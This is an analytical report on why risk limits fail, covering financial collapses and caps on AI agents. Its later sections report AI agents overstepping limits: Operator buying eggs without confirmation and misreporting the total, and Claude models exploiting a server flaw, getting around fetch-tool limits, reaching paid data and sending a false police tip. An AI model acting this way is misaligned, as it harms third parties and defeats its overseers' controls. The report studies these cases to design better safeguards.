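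None of the three remedies would stop a lab from moving to a country with weaker rules. To prevent that, Mehta proposes international minimum standards and export controls on countries that refuse to adopt them. Mehta thinks agreement among the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would help a great deal. Reaching it would probably be slow, since the United States took three years to extend its own chip restrictions from foreign subsidiaries to rented chips.

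## Investigations of limits that failed

A limit can also fail when nobody evades it. It may be too loose to matter or leave out part of the risk. People may ignore a breach, or react only after the money is lost. Investigators found all of these faults across four financial failures between 2012 and 2022, often several in the same case.

### Archegos and the margin that stood still

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021. Credit Suisse, one of several banks that had financed its bets on shares, lost about $5.5 billion. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to find out why. The resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (Credit Suisse, 2021) harshly criticizes the bank.

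Most of the bets were swaps, in which the bank paid Archegos when a share's price rose and Archegos paid the bank when the price fell. Banks normally buy the shares to offset such a deal. If Archegos stopped paying, the bank would be left holding shares that had lost value, and initial margin was supposed to cover that loss.

Until 2019, Credit Suisse required margin averaging 20% of the position on Archegos's swaps. Archegos asked for less, arguing that another broker charged lower rates, and the bank cut the standard rate to 7.5%. This was defensible at the time because Archegos was using the swaps mainly to bet on falling prices, and those bets partly offset the shares it held elsewhere in the bank. Within a year the swaps were mostly bets on rising prices, but the margin stayed low.

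The bank also fixed the margin in dollars on the day each swap began. Archegos would post $7.5 million on $100 million of shares. If the shares doubled in price, the bank would have $200 million at risk and still only $7.5 million of margin, or 3.75%. By September 2020, the average margin across Archegos's swaps had fallen to 5.9%.

Credit Suisse had other limits that should have caught this. One was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, an estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the most extreme 5% of outcomes. By August 2020 the estimate was nearly $530 million, but staff had stopped trusting it after the bank changed the calculation that January. Another limit allowed a loss of $250 million in a simulated market crash, and in July 2020 the simulated loss reached $828 million. The trading side then persuaded the risk managers to simulate a milder "Bad Week"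 instead. Archegos was still at almost twice its limit, whereas JPMorgan's change of model had ended its breach. In early 2021 Credit Suisse lowered Archegos's credit rating and raised both limits at the same time.

The bank had the right to demand more margin on three days' notice, but it was afraid of losing the client. The manager in charge of setting margins had previously spent several years selling the bank's services to Archegos. In February 2021 the bank's engineers worked out that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps followed the same margin rules as its ordinary share loans. The manager asked for a gentler version, which came to about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal, and events then moved quickly:

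- **8 March:** A risk committee heard that the bank had $20 billion of positions with Archegos, four times as much as with the next-largest swap client. It gave staff about two weeks to move Archegos to the new margin rules. If there was no progress, they were to ask for $250 million.
- **11–19 March:** Archegos asked for spare collateral that it had kept at the bank, and the bank handed over $2.4 billion.
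- **22–24 March:** Several of Archegos's largest holdings fell, one of them by 20% in a day.
- **25 March:** Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion. Archegos had run out of cash. It told its brokers that it had $120 billion of positions and at most $10 billion of its own money.
- **26 March:** The bank declared a default and began to sell.

If the bank had collected the extra $3 billion in February, its loss might have been closer to $2.5 billion. Archegos might also have moved its bets to another broker or collapsed a month earlier.

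Credit Suisse's risk staff knew that Archegos held large positions in the same shares through other brokers. In February, an analyst warned colleagues that Archegos might have to sell if those brokers also raised their margins. The lawyers concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous", and that people with the power to act did not use it. Commentators often blame the collapse on the fact that each broker saw only its own share of Archegos's positions, which is partly true. The lawyers thought it likely that Archegos had misled the bank about the total.

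### Nickel positions the exchange could not see

The London Metal Exchange (LME) knew much less about the positions that nearly broke its nickel market in March 2022. Several metal producers and traders had sold nickel futures, mostly to protect themselves against a fall in price. When the price rose, they owed variation margin immediately, long before they could sell their metal at the higher price. Some bought back their futures to stop the losses, which set off a margin spiral that drove the price up further, known as a short squeeze.

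The London Metal Exchange's *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023) includes the full review, which the exchange commissioned from a consulting firm. The reviewers found that the legal position limits were too high to have any effect. For most delivery dates, one client could hold 80,200 contracts of six tonnes each, or 481,000 tonnes, about a sixth of the world's annual nickel use. The four largest sellers each had between 13,000 and 24,000 contracts, so they could have tripled their positions without exceeding the limit.

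The exchange also had an accountability level of 6,000 contracts, above which it could ask for an explanation. On 4 March, five of the ten largest sellers were above it, even counting only their positions on the exchange. But LME staff were worried about traders cornering the market, so they usually asked only about large positions for a single delivery date, not large total positions.

Much of the risk was also off the exchange, in private deals between sellers and their brokers. Only two of the ten largest sellers had all their positions on the exchange, and three had none there. The ten used five brokers each on average, and at least one used twelve. Each broker knew about its own deals, while the exchange sometimes mistook the part it could see for the whole position. In 2021 the London Metal Exchange had proposed that brokers report private deals. It later said it had dropped the proposal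 because brokers complained about reporting the same deals twice, since regulators already received similar reports.

The squeeze began on Friday 4 March, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears about nickel supplies. The nickel price rose 7%, and the exchange's clearing house called for $3.5 billion in margin, mostly because of nickel. Initial margin on nickel had averaged 7.6% of the price, but on Monday the price rose 69%, from $29,770 a tonne to $50,300. Monday's margin calls came to more than $12 billion, and several brokers paid late. The clearing house stopped making new calls in the early afternoon, partly because a manager thought they were adding to the stress. At 4 p.m. a committee discussed capping the price and decided against it.

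The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), a decision by Britain's markets regulator, describes what happened that night. The exchange's price bands were software controls that rejected orders too far from recent prices. Two employees in Hong Kong usually watched the market from 1 a.m. to 7.30 a.m. London time. They had been taught that the bands were meant to catch typing errors and faulty algorithms, so they widened the bands when genuine orders were rejected. Nobody had told them that managers in London were considering whether to halt trading.

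- **1.00 a.m., Tuesday 8 March:** Trading opened at about $50,000.
- **4.49 a.m.:** The price passed $60,000. Traders were complaining about rejected orders, and the Hong Kong team switched the bands off.
- **About 5.30 a.m.:** A board member woke up and saw the price on a phone.
- **5.44 a.m.:** The price passed $70,000.
- **6.08 a.m.:** It reached $101,365, then fell to about $80,000 within half an hour.
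- **7.30 a.m.:** Senior managers met and decided to suspend trading.
- **8.15 a.m.:** Trading stopped.

The team had already stretched the wider band, which still limited price rises to $6,000 an hour. Once it was off, the price rose $41,365 in 79 minutes. The managers who suspended trading did not learn until about a day later that the bands had been off.

By then the clearing house's software had calculated $19.7 billion of new margin calls. One broker had already told the exchange it would default if it had to pay at the new prices. The exchange never made those calls. It cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth $13.4 billion. This spared the buyers, many of whom had been trying to escape the squeeze, but hurt the firms that had sold to them at the highest prices. Two of the firms that lost out, Elliott and Jane Street, went to court. According to Mondaq's *FCA fines London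 Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*, the High Court ruled that the cancellation was lawful.

The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million for poor controls and training. It also found that private deals were the largest driver of the price swings. Brokers whose clients had missed margin payments on those deals were buying on the exchange to protect themselves. The Oliver Wyman reviewers agreed about the private deals. However, the exchange had excluded its own decision-making from their work, so the regulator's account is the better guide to what happened overnight.

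The reviewers also found some evidence that the clearing system was more resilient than it looked. Every broker met Monday's margin calls within 24 hours, although the price had risen three times as much as in the worst case of a recent official stress test. No one knows whether the brokers could also have met Tuesday's calls, because the exchange cancelled the trades first.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

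Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had less than an hour to act, whereas in nickel more than a day passed between the first alarming price rise and the halt. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong at Knight on 1 August 2012. Knight agreed to the findings in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of them.

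Knight's order-routing software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. That server still had Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. A change in 2005 had disconnected the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the program afterwards. The setting that turned on the new code also turned on Power Peg.

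- **8.01 a.m.:** An internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened. Nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.
- **9.30 a.m.:** The market opened. Seven servers worked properly. The eighth sent out small orders for each customer order it received and, with no working counter, kept sending them after the customer's order was complete.
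- **Within about a second:** At the average rate for the whole episode, the unwanted shares would have passed the $2 million limit on the account where they were piling up. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order.
- **The following minutes:** Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these had come from.
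- **Later:** Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. This activated Power Peg on those as well.
- **About 10.15 a.m.:** The orders stopped.

The router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of some shares and sold a net $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million getting rid of them. It had built up these unwanted positions at about $148 million a minute. The faulty algorithm the SEC had imagined two years earlier, when it explained the Market Access Rule, ran at more than twice that rate but for only two minutes.

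Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. Comparing the two would have revealed the problem almost at once. A cap on the whole firm's positions, even a generous one, would also have worked. A hypothetical cap of $100 million would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

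Knight had seen a warning sign the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not check whether other systems could also send bad orders. In the 2012 certificate, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and nobody noticed the difference. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

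### One electricity trader and other members' money

Nasdaq Clearing, a clearing house in Stockholm, could see the position that hurt it and, unlike Knight, had no trouble with runaway software. Einar Aas, a Norwegian, traded electricity contracts with his own money and was the only individual among the members of its commodities market. In September 2018 the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices widened sharply. Aas's margin did not cover his losses and he could not supply more, so the clearing house declared him in default on the morning of 11 September.

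The loss used up the trader's margin and left a hole of €114 million. *Nasdaq Clearing fined 36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default* (Buli, 2021) reported that other members had two business days to cover the loss or face default themselves. The order of payments at a clearing house is meant to work this way, but it made companies that had never dealt with the trader, and had made no mistake in their own trading, pay for his bets.

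*Warning and administrative fine* (2021), the decision in the case by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, put much of the blame on the clearing house's membership rules, which did not ensure that members had enough money. The clearing house also did too little to check on members after admitting them, and it kept derivative contracts for too long after the default, which exposed it to further price moves. Finansinspektionen fined it 300 million kronor, about $36 million.

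In November 2018 Nasdaq Clearing had also told the regulator about a configuration error that had made some margin calls too small. Two days after announcing the fine, Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not established any link between the error and the losses of 2018, though some news reports suggested that the error had caused the shortfall.

Nasdaq Clearing appealed. According to Buli, it argued that there was room for improvement, but that the default had also shown that "our system worked". The argument has some merit, since the default fund exists for days when margin falls short, but it doesn't explain why the clearing house had let one person take on a position that could do so much damage. A Stockholm court upheld the fine, according to PostTrade 360.

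### Comparing the causes

| Cause | Archegos | Nickel | Knight Capital | Nasdaq Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set wrongly | Margin too low and fixed in dollars | Limit far above the largest positions | No cap for the whole firm | Margin too small for the loss |
| Total nobody could see | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Breach nobody enforced | Yes, for about a year | Accountability level only | Yes, the $2 million account limit | No evidence of one |
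| Stop that came too late | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

A wrongly set limit is the only cause that appears in every column, but it was probably decisive only at Nasdaq Clearing. Credit Suisse's exposure limits were low enough to give warning a year before the default, and Knight's $2 million limit was, if anything, too strict. Better limits would have helped little in either case, because nothing happened when somebody exceeded the existing ones.

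Not knowing the total mattered most in the nickel case. Archegos is a weaker example of this problem than is commonly believed, because Credit Suisse could have protected itself with the information it already had.

### What a cap on agents would need

**A limit that moves with the exposure.** Credit Suisse set its margin when each swap began and kept it fixed while the position grew. A firm could easily do the same with agents. The firm in the earlier worked example could run 15 agents because it was willing to lose $180,000 in total and each agent could lose $12,000 before anyone stopped it. If somebody later doubles each agent's spending limit to $4,000 an hour, each can lose $24,000, so the firm should cut the number to seven. If it keeps all 15, it could lose $360,000 even though every agent is within its limit. Software should recalculate the cap whenever an agent gets more money or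 a new tool.

A cap can also be so high that it never affects anything. Before 7 March 2022, the LME's wider price band had never blocked an order in any metal, so the exchange's staff had no experience of responding when it did. A firm could compare its caps with what its agents normally use, and occasionally run a test agent into a cap to see whether the agent stops and who responds.

**A total that includes activity elsewhere.** An owner's agents might spend through one payment company, rent computers from two cloud providers and sign contracts by email. Each provider would have accurate records of only its own part, as each nickel broker did. They could all report to whoever enforces the cap, as brokers at the LME have done every week since the squeeze, but weekly reports would be much too slow for most agents. The reports also have to reach the enforcer, and not just another authority.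 Regulators were already receiving reports on private metal deals when the exchange dropped its own plan to collect them.

The alternative is to divide the total in advance. An owner with a $50,000 cap could allot $30,000 of it to the payment company and $10,000 to each cloud provider. Nobody would then need a live total, but agents that ran out of money in one place couldn't use what was left in another. Neither method would count promises agents made by email unless those needed separate approval.

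At Credit Suisse, enforcing the limits on Archegos meant that someone had to choose to upset a valuable client, and for a year nobody did. The bank repeatedly gave Archegos extra time to correct its positions, once as long as five months. Agents that reach their cap should automatically be blocked from taking on anything new unless a person allows it. That person's pay should not depend on what the agents earn, and the permission should expire after a day or two.

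Staff also need to trust the measurement. Credit Suisse's risk managers had some reason to doubt their exposure estimate after the method changed, but they kept using a limit they didn't believe in. If a company thinks its measure of agents' exposure is wrong, it should replace the measure quickly and enforce the old limit until then, so that staff don't get used to ignoring breaches.

**The cap has to apply to the payments and messages that leave the firm.** Knight's checks came too early, before the software that multiplied the orders. An agent that creates helpers, or calls a tool that repeats a failed request, can multiply actions in the same way, and a check on the original instruction would miss this. It would also help to compare the number of outgoing payments and messages with the number of tasks that people requested.

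Who can halt trading or loosen a limit also matters. On the night of the nickel squeeze, junior staff could switch off the price bands by themselves, but only senior managers could halt trading, and they were asleep. Anyone on duty should be able to stop agents that work around the clock, but loosening a cap should require someone more senior. Knight's technicians made things worse by trying to repair the router while it was still trading, which suggests that a faulty system should be disconnected first and diagnosed afterwards. Stopping everything can also do harm, as in the earlier example of a bank's security agents, so the firm has to decide beforehand which agents it can safely disconnect.

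No cap will cover every loss, so somebody has to be able to pay for the rest. Aas's case is a warning for any scheme in which agents share a reserve, because one owner's bad luck could use up money that the others were relying on. The scheme could limit how much of the reserve any one owner can put at risk, and check regularly that owners can pay for losses beyond their deposit. LME managers limited the damage by cancelling trades, but a firm usually can't take back an email or a leaked file.

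### Why failures are a biased sample

Investigators study disasters, which makes limits look worse than they are. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet had to close out about $9 trillion of its interest-rate swaps. It finished within weeks, and Lehman's own margin more than covered the losses. The large clearing houses also survived the market turmoil of March 2020, although central banks were supporting the markets. Neither success received nearly as much scrutiny as the Archegos default. Deutsche Bank also financed Archegos and said it had avoided a loss, but there is no public report on its margin rules comparable to the one on Credit Suisse.

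The London Metal Exchange review lists several older failures, including a sugar trader's default in Paris in 1974 and a palm oil trader's in Kuala Lumpur in 1984. Neither market had a default fund. The Paris clearing house failed, and the Kuala Lumpur exchange eventually closed for good. Nasdaq Clearing had a fund and stayed in business, which is some evidence that the layers of protection behind margin are worth having. But the three cases differ in many other ways, and Nasdaq Clearing's loss may have been smaller relative to the market.

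Selection also makes it hard to tell which mistakes matter. Investigators found ignored warnings at both Credit Suisse and Knight, but these findings alone do not show whether ignoring warnings makes collapse more likely. Suppose that five firms out of 1,000 collapse, and that four of the five had ignored warnings. If 200 of the 1,000 firms ignore warnings, 2% of those firms collapse, compared with about 0.1% of the rest, and ignoring warnings looks very dangerous. If 800 firms ignore them, the rate is 0.5% in both groups, and ignoring warnings is unrelated to collapse. The investigators' reports would be the same in both cases, because they cover only the five firms that collapsed.

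Some of the lessons don't depend on counting. Power Peg kept buying because nothing connected the account's limit to the router, and that missing connection would have been a fault even if Knight had been lucky that morning. The causal role of the nickel price bands is less certain. Some traders told the reviewers that stronger controls could have prevented the squeeze altogether. Others thought the price would have reached the same level more slowly, though most agreed that a slower rise would have been better because it would have given companies time to find cash.

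Reports about AI agents have the same bias. Amazon's $1.8 million overrun made the news, while a cap that stops an agent after $500 is a minor annoyance that nobody writes about. To find out how well caps work, companies would have to record every time a cap stopped an agent and what the agent was trying to do, including the times when the cap wrongly stopped it.

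## Trials and deployments of agents under caps

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade under limits much like those in finance. The models traded on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, from 12 January to 9 March 2026 and made new decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. People monitored the agents but did not overrule individual trades.

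### Six agents with $10,000 each

The caps covered money and tools. Each agent had its own account and could not borrow, receive more money or transfer any out. It could spend at most 15% of the account's value on any one market. Software checked every trade against these limits before sending it to the exchange. The agents could trade, search the web and keep notes, and the software rejected requests for any other tool.

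All six lost money:

| Model | Trades | Final account value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | $8,398 | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | $7,999 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | $7,950 | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | $7,409 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | $6,950 | 30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | $6,925 | 30.8% |

The caps limited these losses to the money in the accounts. The Kalshi agents lost $14,368 of their combined $60,000, or 24%, and nobody had to cover a debt. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment had only $300 each, but they also had computers, which they used to send fake invoices. The Kalshi agents had 33 times as much cash but no way to send invoices. A cap on money seems to limit exposure well only when a cap on tools prevents the agents from doing damage in other ways. Even in the Kalshi trial, the account balances didn't include the cost of running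 the models.

The caps did much less to stop an agent from losing steadily. The 15% limit was $1,500 at first and shrank with the account, so an agent that lost the maximum bet ten times in a row would have had $1,969 left, an 80% loss. Gemini 3 Pro's account peaked within a day of starting and then declined for the rest of the experiment's first 34 days.

None of the caps stopped an agent once its losses reached a set amount. A rule that closed each account when it fell to $8,000 would have stopped five of the six agents. It would have saved about $2,800, roughly a fifth of their combined loss, if the agents could have sold their contracts at the prices used to value the accounts.

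How much the 15% limit helped is hard to judge, because Zhang and colleagues did not run any agents without it. They adopted it because they feared that a model might bet everything at once, lose and drop out of the experiment. They acknowledge that it also has a drawback. It rules out larger bets even when the agent is right about the odds. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that an event has a 90% chance of happening when the price is 60 cents. If it spends $1,500, it will make $750 on average. If it spends all $10,000, it will make $5,000 on average, but it has a one in ten chance of losing everything.

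From 9 February, the models could also trade with real money on another exchange, Polymarket, under the same 15% limit. Their average loss there was only 1.1%, and one model made no trades. The agents could search for their own markets on Polymarket, while on Kalshi they chose from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the agents chose better markets or Polymarket's prices were more favourable. Either way, the size of the losses seems to have depended on much more than the cap.

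### What a limit on each market misses

The 15% limit applied to each market separately, even when the same factor could affect several of them. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were about the weather. An agent with the maximum in each of five weather markets would have 75% of its money in weather, and one bad forecast could make it lose several of those bets.

Something like this happened to Grok 4.20, until then the most successful model. On 11 February, several of its related bets lost money together, and its account fell from $10,196 to $9,279 in less than six hours, the largest single-session fall of the experiment. This was a mild example of the problem, because the limit would have allowed the agent to lose $1,529 on a single bet. Zhang and colleagues plan to add checks for correlation.

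The paper mentions that trades often failed because nobody would take the other side, but it doesn't report how often the 15% limit blocked one. Six agents are too few to show that caps like these are secure. If each agent had a 39% chance of finding a way around the caps, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the six did. The agents' 2,916 trades can't be counted as separate tests, because trades by the same model are not independent.

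### Hard limits and alerts

Most companies that use agents do so in ordinary business rather than in experiments, and they have to rely on the controls their suppliers offer. A spending control on an AI account can be a hard limit or an alert. A hard limit blocks further use once the bill reaches a set amount. An alert only sends a message, and the agent keeps spending until somebody reads it and acts.

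The difference between an alert and a hard limit is largest for fast agents. The ledger agent in Mandiant's report spent more than $800 a minute. If its owner had set an alert at $5,000 and taken half an hour to respond, the bill would have reached about $30,000. A hard limit would have stopped the agent at $5,000 if the supplier's meter was up to date. If the meter ran ten minutes late, the agent could have spent another $8,000 or so before the limit took effect.

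A hard limit on an account applies to the combined spending of every agent that uses it, so an agent can't get more money by creating helpers. But the limit doesn't cover what the same owner's agents spend with another supplier. Reaching it also cuts off every agent on the account, including those that have done nothing wrong.

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes a trial of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery sites that had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the minimum order there was $20, so it moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert from his credit card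 app, which came too late to stop it. Operator then reported the wrong total, $19.68.

Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything. OpenAI acknowledged that it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. This safeguard was weak because it relied on the agent itself to stop and ask. Instacart received an order from Fowler's account with a valid card and had no obvious reason to refuse it.

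A spending cap enforced from outside the agent would have prevented the purchase, but Fowler had no reason to think of one. He only wanted to know a price, so the right cap was zero. A default cap of zero, which the customer has to raise before an agent can buy anything, would probably prevent more mistakes of this kind than a carefully chosen budget.

### What payment limits count

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules that puts the customer's limits in a record that other companies can check. The record is called a mandate. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, explains that one mandate covers what the customer wants to buy and another covers how they want to pay. If the customer is present, they see the final order and approve it. If they are not, the purchase works roughly like this:

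1. The customer approves an open mandate, which contains limits such as a budget and the cards the agent may use.
2. The agent chooses the goods and gets a final order from the merchant.
3. A closed mandate authorises payment for that order. It contains a digital fingerprint of the order, which would no longer match if anyone changed the order afterwards.
4. The merchant's payment processor accepts or rejects the mandate, and the agent gets a signed receipt.

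Under AP2, card networks and the company that holds the customer's payment details also receive the payment mandate. This improves on Operator's safeguard because companies other than the agent's developer can check the payment against the limits. The SEC's rule similarly gives control of the checks to the broker rather than the customer whose algorithm is trading.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a customer can set. An amount range limits each payment, and if the agent can reuse the mandate, a budget limits the total. Without the budget, an agent allowed to pay up to $50 at a time could spend $500 in ten payments. The customer can also restrict which merchants the agent may pay.

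The budget applies to one mandate, so if a customer approves a $200 budget for each of five agents, the agents can spend $1,000 between them without exceeding any limit. The customer's bank could add up the payments if they all came from the same card, but not if the agents used cards from different banks. Position limits avoid this problem by adding up the positions in all the accounts that one person controls.

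| Cap | What it counts | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction Arena, 15% limit | One agent's spending on one market | Bets on related markets |
| Prediction Arena, separate accounts | All of one agent's trading | The cost of running the model |
| Hard limit with an AI supplier | Every agent on one account | Spending with other suppliers |
| AP2 amount range | One payment | Repeated payments |
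| AP2 budget | All payments under one mandate | The owner's other mandates |

Mandates help only if merchants ask for them. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The agent may still have permission, granted weeks earlier, to use the customer's account. The retailer sees only that this permission is valid, while the instruction not to buy stays with the company that runs the agent. Each company's records are accurate, but none shows that the purchase broke the customer's instruction.

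The egg purchase went wrong in much the same way. AP2 would have blocked it only if Instacart had known it was dealing with an agent and asked for a mandate. Operator was using a browser and Fowler's own login, so it could easily have been mistaken for Fowler.

Fortune reports that a US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for customers to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also have a federal agency identify or develop standards for verifying that a customer authorized an agent. But the bill would not expressly require anyone to link the records of the agent's developer, the retailer and the payment company. Without that link, a customer could still struggle to prove that an agent went beyond its task.

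Mastercard offers its own system, Agent Pay. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* describes a customer who asks an agent to watch ticket prices and buy seats within a set budget. A related service lets machines pay each other within set limits. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, said that people would be able to refuse a purchase if an agent went rogue. That seems realistic for concert tickets, but people would have to rely mostly on the limits when machines pay each other many times a minute.

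Umoh points out that an agent could also stay within its budget and still book a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. A budget caps the cost of this mistake but doesn't make it less likely. Naming the permitted dates in the mandate would help with flights, but customers can't anticipate every way a purchase could be wrong.

Mastercard has also released Verifiable Intent, a specification it developed with Google that other companies can use to record what a customer authorised. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* explains that when the customer is absent, the merchant gets enough information to judge whether to ask for more confirmation. The merchant may not be the best judge, because asking could lose it the sale. It would have a better reason to ask if it had to refund mistaken purchases. Credit Suisse had a similar conflict of interest when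 it decided how hard to press Archegos for margin.

These documents explain what the limits are supposed to do. Measuring how well the limits work would require records of the purchases they blocked and the unwanted purchases they allowed.

### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Payment limits wouldn't have covered most of what Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

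Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that in most cases Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't finish a task. This is a problem for any cap, because an agent that reaches its cap can't finish its task. The limits on the fetching tool were a real cap, and they failed. A spending cap would also have missed the models that reached paid data, because they avoided the fee and so spent nothing.

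The most widely reported case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

The model's instructions had not clearly forbidden sending the tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions misses whatever its author did not foresee. Prediction Arena instead used a list of permitted tools, which blocked everything else by default. Such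 a list is easy to write for an agent that only has to trade, but much harder for one that is supposed to use arbitrary websites.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The firm in the earlier worked example assumed it could notice and stop a faulty agent in six hours, and 72 days is 288 times as long. Cheap, harmless-looking actions are probably the hardest to notice, because they don't show up on a bill.

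The harm in this case was small because the police website marked the tip as spam and nobody passed it to investigators. Anthropic says all the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less serious than the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier. But the website, not Anthropic, limited the damage from the tip, and an agent's owner can't count on every recipient to have a good filter.

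Neither this case nor the egg purchase shows how often agents get past their limits, because Fowler wrote about a week with one agent and Anthropic described examples without giving a rate. The cases do show that written instructions and a promise to ask first are weaker than limits that software outside the agent enforces, and that even such a limit can fail if the agent has another way to reach the same thing.

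### Access that depends on monitoring

The limits on trading and payments don't depend on how much of the agents' activity anyone can check. Prediction Arena's agents could each control $10,000 whether one person was watching or ten. An AP2 budget reflects what a customer is willing to spend, and a customer with 50 agents doesn't have to show that they read the receipts. An oversight ratio would require budgets to shrink if checking fell behind.

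Anthropic's response to its own incidents came closer to this. According to The Straits Times, the company turned off internet access for Claude in all internal tests until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviours like these". It took a resource away from its agents until it could better check how they used it.

The measure was still much cruder than an oversight ratio. Access was either on or off, and it was turned off for every test, including those that had caused no trouble. The measure also came after the incidents, like a margin call in a crisis. A rule based on tested monitoring might have restricted access before July.

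Anthropic also decides for itself when its monitoring is good enough, and "reliably" is vague. A number would make the condition easier to check. If the company planted 59 unwanted form submissions and its monitors caught every one, it could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of submissions like those. An outside tester could run the same exercise and repeat it whenever Anthropic changed the model or the monitors.
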